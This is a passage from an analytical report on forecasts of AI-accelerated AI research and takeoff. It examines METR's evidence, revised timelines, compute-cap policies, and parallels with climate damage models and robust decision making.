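The shape of the index is also disputed. Mowshowitz notes that the public AI models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, with the same rate before and after. Including unreleased models rules that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both a jump and a change of slope, and this also matched quite well. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos. If part of the rise was a jump, there is less acceleration to attribute to AI.

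*nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises an objection that is harder to answer. The slope for OpenAI's models underwent a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may have had its boost from reasoning later.

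METR's removed evidence may answer this, and METR did see the possibility of other causes in late 2025. I don't think anyone can decide between the two explanations from the public data, but their predictions differ. After a one-time boost, the index should keep rising at its new rate or fall back, whereas if AI is driving it, the rate should keep increasing as the AI improves.

### How the forecast moved to 2027

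Three months before METR's report, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the project, gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues responded on 10 November by greatly revising their forecasts. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They consider this milestone reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

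In February they had graded research speed-up as behind the scenario. On the November estimate, it was five months ahead.

Several simple extrapolations supported the new date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks continue their trend | late 2027 |
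| Uplift gained per index point keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Apart from the last, these methods mostly don't rely on the feedback loop. The first, for instance, only requires the recent pace to continue. The 2027 date therefore depends less on assumptions about runaway growth than its critics might think. It still depends on Anthropic's recent pace being typical of the next year, and most of the methods use one company's data.

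The last row deserves more suspicion. The project kept its equations and parameter ranges, discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's figure, and took the median of the rest. This is a standard way to update a model when its equations are right. But when a model gives a probability of less than 4 per cent to what happened, an equation may be wrong. Discarding runs can't account for that possibility because every remaining run uses the same equations, so the only explanation left is that the parameters were extreme. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. A direct test of research taste could check this now.

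The project also tried keeping only runs that had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November. This made the forecast later, since those runs sped up more gradually. The forecast date therefore depends on a second uncertain number, the estimate of the speed-up in the recent past.

### Cotra's chain of multiplications

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be if AI has doubled the pace of progress. She had not seen the redacted parts of METR's report. Her argument applies equations from earlier in this report, one after another.

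Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each normally supplies half, and compute stays on its old trend, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If algorithms supply two-thirds, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. She then assumes a Cobb-Douglas form in which labour and experiments have equal weight, so labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

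Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten for this reason and calls it very uncertain. The research equation gives a wide range of values, depending on β and how long the faster pace lasts. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year and now improve 2.5 times as fast. With β at 0.5, researchers would need an uplift of 14 after six months at that pace and 32 after a year. With β at 0.3, they would need 10 and 17.

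Cotra's headline conclusion, superintelligence within a year, also assumes that the acceleration compounds. Better AI must keep raising the uplift fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research. This is demanding, because by her own argument progress would slow towards its old rate if the uplift stayed constant at tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether this condition holds and found that it was not yet met. Cotra presents her result as a naive extrapolation, which seems the right label.

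### What the critics dispute

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has strong reason to let them run more experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI. If experiment compute did rise above its trend, the starting number in Cotra's chain is too large.

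Tadepalli also doubts the uplift itself. Cotra noted that an uplift of about ten agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, but those reports were emoji reactions in informal polls. Tadepalli considers a more modest sevenfold speed-up. If a team's output rises with the square root of its size, making everyone seven times as fast has the same effect as having 49 times as many people, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of headcount, which implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

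This is a better way to ask the question because it makes people consider what they would give up. But OpenAI's researchers were comparing frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that already helped them, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. They also work at a different company. The true figure for Anthropic is probably between 1.3 and 12, which could mean anything from a minor convenience to the start of an intelligence explosion.

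Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the project's update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration produce large differences in dates.

### Which equations has the record tested?

The failures before 2026 were mostly in inputs and early values. Davidson's growth rates were too low, and *AI 2027* assigned AI too much influence on research before it could automate coding. The November result suggests that the replacement, the AI Futures Model, assigned AI too little influence at that stage. This is evidence against the lower part of the model's automation curve or the numbers in it, though underestimating research taste would produce the same failure.

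In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) examines each link in the loop separately. Better AI seems to add much more research labour than he had thought. He changed his mind less about the last link, from research effort to better AI. The two links are connected. If progress has sped up and AI did not supply the extra labour, then either hiring or experiments also grew faster than before, or each unit of research effort now achieves more.

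He made only a minor update on the middle link, from labour to total research effort. METR's result is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps without extra chips, but it can't distinguish between more moderate views. In a CES function with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can at most double however much labour a company adds, so a 2.5-fold speed-up of algorithms would be impossible with experiments on trend. The same speed-up would take 11 times the labour with an elasticity of 0.71, about 8 times with 0.83 and about 6 times with 1. Nobody knows Anthropic's uplift well enough to tell a 6-fold increase in labour from an 11-fold one, though these elasticities imply very different limits on how far extra labour could eventually speed up research.

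The rest of the chain concerns AI that does not exist yet. It includes the ceiling on automation, research taste beyond the best humans, and diminishing returns when effort rises a thousandfold. Tadepalli adds the step from automating AI research to outperforming experts in every field, which may depend on collecting data outside AI research. METR's study provides no evidence about that step, and the forecasts for 2028 assume it is short.

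## When should a model with untested equations guide policy?

Suppose a government wants to slow automated AI research by halving the computing power that laboratories may use for experiments. What it gains depends on how easily research labour can replace experiments. The table uses the CES function with equal weights and gives the fall in research output when experiment compute drops from 1 to 0.5:

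| Elasticity of substitution | Labour at 1, before automation | Labour at 100, after automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 27% | 5% |

Before automation, the three curves give nearly the same results, so testing the cap in an ordinary laboratory would reveal little about which is right. After automation, the cap either halves research or barely affects it, depending on the curve. With an elasticity of 2, even a total ban on experiments would remove only 17 per cent of output. This result is hard to believe and would count against the curve in an extreme-condition test. But the curve could still be roughly right when experiments are halved, even if it is wrong when they are banned.

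### How the AI Futures Project estimates the effect of a cap

Larsen and Dean (2026), members of the AI Futures Project, propose a cap of this kind in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want AI companies to publish audited accounts of how they use their chips, and to devote at most 15 per cent of their computing to research that makes AI more capable. The company in the paper's example devotes 64 per cent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, and they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

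The project's modellers have also estimated what happens if a company has a tenth of its present computing power for research instead of a constant supply. In the median case, takeoff is about six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. To get this figure they had to change an equation. Their model normally multiplies all the training computation so far by the present efficiency of algorithms, E = C × S. Cutting C tenfold would remove nine-tenths of the AI's effective compute overnight, as if the company had deleted its best model. Cutting only the growth of C would be too mild, because each new algorithm would still upgrade computation that the company spent years ago. The modellers therefore let effective compute build up over time:

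dE/dt = T × S

T is the rate at which the company spends computation on training, so a new algorithm now improves only new training. While T and S grow at steady rates, the old and new versions of E stay proportional to each other, so no record of steady growth could have shown which was right. The difference appears only when a policy breaks the trend.

Let f be the factor by which research effort falls at once after a tenfold cut, and β the exponent for how quickly research gets harder. Once growth rates have settled, progress is slower by a factor of

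N = (f × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

When β is 0.5, an f of 5 gives a slowdown of 6.3, and an f of 2.5 gives 4.0. The modellers estimated today's link between experiments and research effort by polling AI researchers. They assume that the company cuts experiments, AI researchers and training in the same proportion, and that it never has to train a model from scratch. Training one from scratch would make the real slowdown larger.

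These figures allow a rough check on the one-year estimate. A 4.3-fold cut, from 64 to 15 per cent, slows progress about threefold by the same rule. An explosion that would have lasted six months would then take a year longer.

The effect also depends on when growth in computing power stops. In an earlier run with Kokotajlo's settings, stopping all growth at the start of 2027 moved the projected date of automated coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it two years later moved the date only to March 2031.

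Other equations change the forecast more than the cap does. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, modified the project's model by splitting research taste into two skills: judging whether a small result will hold up at large scale, and judging whether it will be useful outside the test. The untested assumption that AI improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast delays the arrival of AI that beats top experts by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029.

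*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth of time horizons as proportional to the growth of computing power. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, some milestones arrive seven years later than the trend implies. Taken literally, the equation means that a freeze on computing power would stop the growth of horizons, whereas in the AI Futures Model progress would continue more slowly. In two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the paper finds that horizons rise with training compute roughly as its theory predicts. This supports the link from training to horizons but provides little evidence about the link from experiments to better algorithms, which determines what a freeze would do.

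### A safeguard that could become a hazard

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario, called Plan A, holds back new algorithms but keeps adding data centres, partly so that companies have enough computing power to use safer but less efficient methods.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the extra chips would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. It uses the project's own estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Under Plan A, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. An explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040, so one that would otherwise last a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

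The second figure comes from raising an estimate for one tenfold change to the fourth power. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a company has. If four of the 52 weeks are waits of this kind, the explosion takes about six weeks in 2033 and four in 2040. That is still alarming, but the extra time matters if the other side needs several days to detect a breach, as Forethought fears, because a delay that would be fatal in a faster explosion is perhaps tolerable in a slower one. Slower explosions do less to address Forethought's highest-ranked concern, which is that a government might choose not to destroy a cheating country's data centres, as Plan A requires, because it would lose its own too.

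Both policy arguments depend on how tightly experiments limit research. If the limit is tight, a cap on computing power works well and a stockpile of chips is dangerous. Both effects are smaller if labour can easily replace experiments.

Much of the case for Plan A comes from outside the model. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, concedes that a simple slowdown is "not robustly good". The co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent with a well-run ten-year version of the plan, 50 per cent with a uniform cap on computing power and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These personal judgements affect the argument far more than any output of the equations.

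### The damage curve in DICE

Climate economists have been having this dispute for decades. *GATE* calls itself an integrated assessment model, the term economists use for Nordhaus's DICE. In DICE, emissions warm the planet, warming destroys a share of economic output, and the model searches for the carbon tax that best balances the damage against the cost of cutting emissions. With T as warming in degrees Celsius, the share of output lost in versions from around 2010 was close to

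1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)²)

For small losses this is almost exactly quadratic, so twice the warming does four times the damage. Martin Weitzman, in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), added a steeper term:

1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

Weitzman chose the new numbers so that output falls by half at 6 degrees of warming and by 99 per cent at 12. Both points were judgements, informed by research on tipping points and on how much heat people can survive.

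| Warming | Loss, quadratic | Loss, Weitzman | Extra loss per further degree, quadratic | Extra loss per further degree, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5° | 0.53% | 0.54% | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 3° | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 4° | 3.7% | 8.9% | 1.8 points | 9.9 points |
| 6° | 7.9% | 50% | 2.4 points | 26 points |

At 1.5 degrees, close to today's warming, economic statistics could not distinguish the two curves. World3's extraction curve had the same weakness, since its data came from the flat part. The carbon tax depends on the last two columns because it is supposed to equal the harm done by one more tonne. At 4 degrees, Weitzman's curve makes that harm more than five times as large. Wouter Botzen and Jeroen van den Bergh put his curve into DICE in *How Sensitive Is Nordhaus to Weitzman?* (2012), and the recommended emissions cuts became much stronger.

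Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thought it was misleading to use such models to guide climate policy. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he answered the title's question with "very little". He argued that economists knew almost nothing about the damage high temperatures would cause, so modellers could only "make up functional forms and corresponding parameter values". The precision of the results hid this guesswork from the people using them.

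Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock gave the main reply in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017). They argued that American agencies need a value for the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide because they have to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations, and that researchers can improve a model one piece at a time if its assumptions are documented. A federal appeals court had already ruled in 2007 that the government could not leave out the value of cutting emissions because it was uncertain, since that value was "certainly not zero".

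The reply is right that a decision always implies a number. In January 2025 a presidential order criticized the social cost of carbon for having "a poor basis in empirical science", and in May the White House told agencies to stop putting a price on emissions unless a law required it. Pindyck's criticism could just as easily have led to a higher number. When he surveyed experts in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), their answers implied $200 a tonne or more, or $80 to $100 once he trimmed outliers and kept only confident respondents. Both figures were well above the government's model-based estimates.

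The defence works less well for the shape of the curve. In the 2023 version of DICE, Lint Barrage and Nordhaus raised the damage at 3 degrees to 3.1 per cent of output, including half a percentage point added by judgement for effects that the studies omit, but they kept the damage function quadratic.

### Eight hundred curves on held-back data

Economists have tried to replace these judgements with statistics, by measuring how countries' output changes in unusually hot years. They still have to choose whether their equation makes heat affect the level of output or its growth. Suppose the first hot year lowers output by 1 per cent under either form. After 75 equally hot years, output is still 1 per cent lower if heat affects its level, but 53 per cent lower if heat affects growth, because each year's loss is then permanent.

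In *The GDP-Temperature Relationship* (2021), Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton fitted 800 plausible equations relating temperature to GDP and compared how well each predicted data held back from the fitting. Many different equations did equally well, including some in which temperature had no effect. The best-performing models of GDP growth gave a 95 per cent range for 2100 from an 84 per cent loss of output to a 359 per cent gain. Models of the level of GDP centred on losses of 1 to 3 per cent, similar to those in DICE.

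Takeoff models lack this kind of test, and its result is discouraging. The held-back data ruled out little because those years were about as warm as the others. The team did find some evidence for level effects when they let temperature act with a delay. That test distinguishes the two forms better because their predictions differ on whether output recovers.

Later estimates have not converged. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz estimated in *The Economic Commitment of Climate Change* (2024) that past emissions and the inertia of the economy had already committed the world to a 19 per cent loss of income by about 2050. A group of central banks used their damage curve in its scenarios for testing financial risk. In August 2025, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the result depended heavily on faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan. Leaving it out cut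 the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62 per cent to 23 per cent. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. After correcting the data and adding statistical controls, Kotz and colleagues put the mid-century loss at 17 per cent, with a wider uncertainty range.

Also in 2025, Timothy Neal, Ben Newell and Andy Pitman changed the equation instead of the data in *Reconsidering the Macroeconomic Damage of Severe Warming*. In earlier models, each country's output depended only on its own weather, though droughts elsewhere can disrupt its trade. Adding global temperature to the equation raised the projected loss of output in 2100 under high emissions from about 11 per cent to 40. It also lowered the amount of warming that best balanced costs and benefits from 2.7 degrees to 1.7.

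Most governments set temperature targets without waiting for agreement on the damage curve, and used models to look for cheap ways to meet them. This made their decisions depend less on the curve, which was the least certain equation, though choosing a target still requires some view of the damage.

### Model, intuition or neither

titotal's objection to *AI 2027* was partly about method and partly about how people used it. As a physicist, titotal expects a model to have strong conceptual reasons or a good record against data before anyone makes decisions with it, and thought that this one had neither. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, because it would be shaky too and could make people overconfident. The advice was to look for "plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty" and avoid actions that would be disastrous if the forecast were wrong.

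In its reply, the AI Futures Project argues that nobody can avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is betting on when AI will be able to do legal work, even if they never think about it. It says the alternative to a flawed model is intuition, and that a model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Lifland adds that "extreme uncertainty" doesn't tell people how to plan, because spreading the probability of human-level AI evenly over the next thousand years calls for quite different plans from taking AI companies' expectations a little seriously.

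titotal's standard would have ruled out nearly every estimate of climate damage, and the history of those estimates suggests that it is too strict as a general rule. But it fits some decisions better than others. Suppose that law school is worth it unless the chance of being overtaken by AI exceeds 40 per cent. If one believable equation gives 10 per cent and another gives 30, the student can go, and the dispute between the equations doesn't matter. If they give 30 and 60, an untested choice of curve is making the decision. A costly and irreversible step should then need better evidence than a cheap one that the student can undo.

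Some evidence supports the project's claim about intuition. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. Simple formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average, and experts were clearly better in no more than 16 per cent of the studies. But those formulas predicted cases similar to many that researchers had already seen, and a formula's consistency helps less when a takeoff model has to predict one event unlike anything in its data.

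The model and intuition are not really separate either. Since December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* has carried a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Writing the judgements down as equations is still useful because other people can then find mistakes in them, as titotal did, but readers may trust a guess more once it has passed through a simulation. The corrections to the *AI 2027* model moved its dates towards Lifland's later personal forecast, which supports using the model and intuition together and suggests that intuition was the better guide on that occasion.

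The project also compares its scenarios to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which military planners use without expecting them to predict the war. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran one such game 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), varying the assumptions. In most runs China failed to conquer Taiwan, with heavy losses on all sides. The report drew its advice on missiles and shelters from problems that kept recurring, and it did not forecast the year of an invasion.

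This is a good defence of *AI 2027* as a story and of *AI 2040*, which argues that writing out a policy step by step exposes difficulties that a summary hides. Like a war game, a scenario is useful if it brings up a problem that planners had missed, even if events never happen that way. This is a weak defence of a median date, because a date is useful only if it is roughly right.

### Policies that work under several equations

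titotal's advice to look for robust plans has a formal version. Steven Bankes, of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, argued in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) that when nobody can validate a model, analysts should stop treating it as a substitute for the real system. They should run many versions, with different equations as well as different numbers, and see which conclusions hold across them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes developed this into robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The analysts start from a proposed policy, search thousands of simulated futures for those in which it fails, and work out what the failures have in common. Then they change the policy and search again.

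The US Bureau of Reclamation used the method with RAND in its 2012 study of the Colorado River. Forecasts of the river's flow differed, so the analysts looked for the conditions in which Lake Mead would run too low. The main conditions were a long-run average flow below about 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. Managers could watch for those conditions without agreeing on a forecast.

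The compute cap can show how the method works. Return to a laboratory with research labour at 100 and experiment compute at 1, and compare three policies by how much research output they remove:

| Policy | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve experiment compute | 50% | 29% | 5% | 41 points |
| Halve research labour | 1% | 29% | 46% | 49 points |
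| Cut both by 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20 points |

Regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best result among the three policies under the same equation. The combined cut never has large regret, because in this function cutting both inputs by 30 per cent cuts output by 30 per cent whatever the elasticity. A government that could not determine the elasticity could still reasonably choose the combined cut.

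Suppose the analysts had left out the elasticity of 0.5 because they thought it too low. Over the two remaining columns, the largest regret is one point for halving labour and 16 points for the combined cut. The method would therefore recommend halving labour, which does almost nothing if the omitted equation is the right one. Adding an extreme equation can distort the choice just as badly, because a rule based on the largest regret gives an absurd case as much influence as a likely one. Analysts can weight the equations instead, but that requires the probabilities they lacked.

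All three equations also share assumptions that the table cannot test, such as that less research output is always a success. To account for Forethought's worry, an analyst would have to include futures in which a deal collapses and the chips saved up during it make the explosion faster. The combined cut might then do worse than no cut. Robust decision making can show that a policy fails under an equation on the list, but it can't test the policy against an equation that nobody thought of.

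Some AI policy proposals follow the same logic without the simulations. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends 23 preparatory measures, such as making more information public about how far companies have automated their research. One of its criteria is that a measure should be useful even if automated AI research turns out to be unlikely. For stronger action, IFP proposes that companies face incentives to move resources away from dangerous research only after that research passes a set threshold.

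In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) warns that plans designed to fit many futures tend to stay abstract, so nobody works through the trade-offs in any single future, and contradictions stay hidden. This is a fair warning about vague plans, but it applies less to a conditional rule that names its threshold, because analysts can try the rule in a series of detailed scenarios.

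A conditional rule still needs timely measurements. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If takeoff lasts only a few months, AI research could be well past the threshold before anyone finishes the next study.
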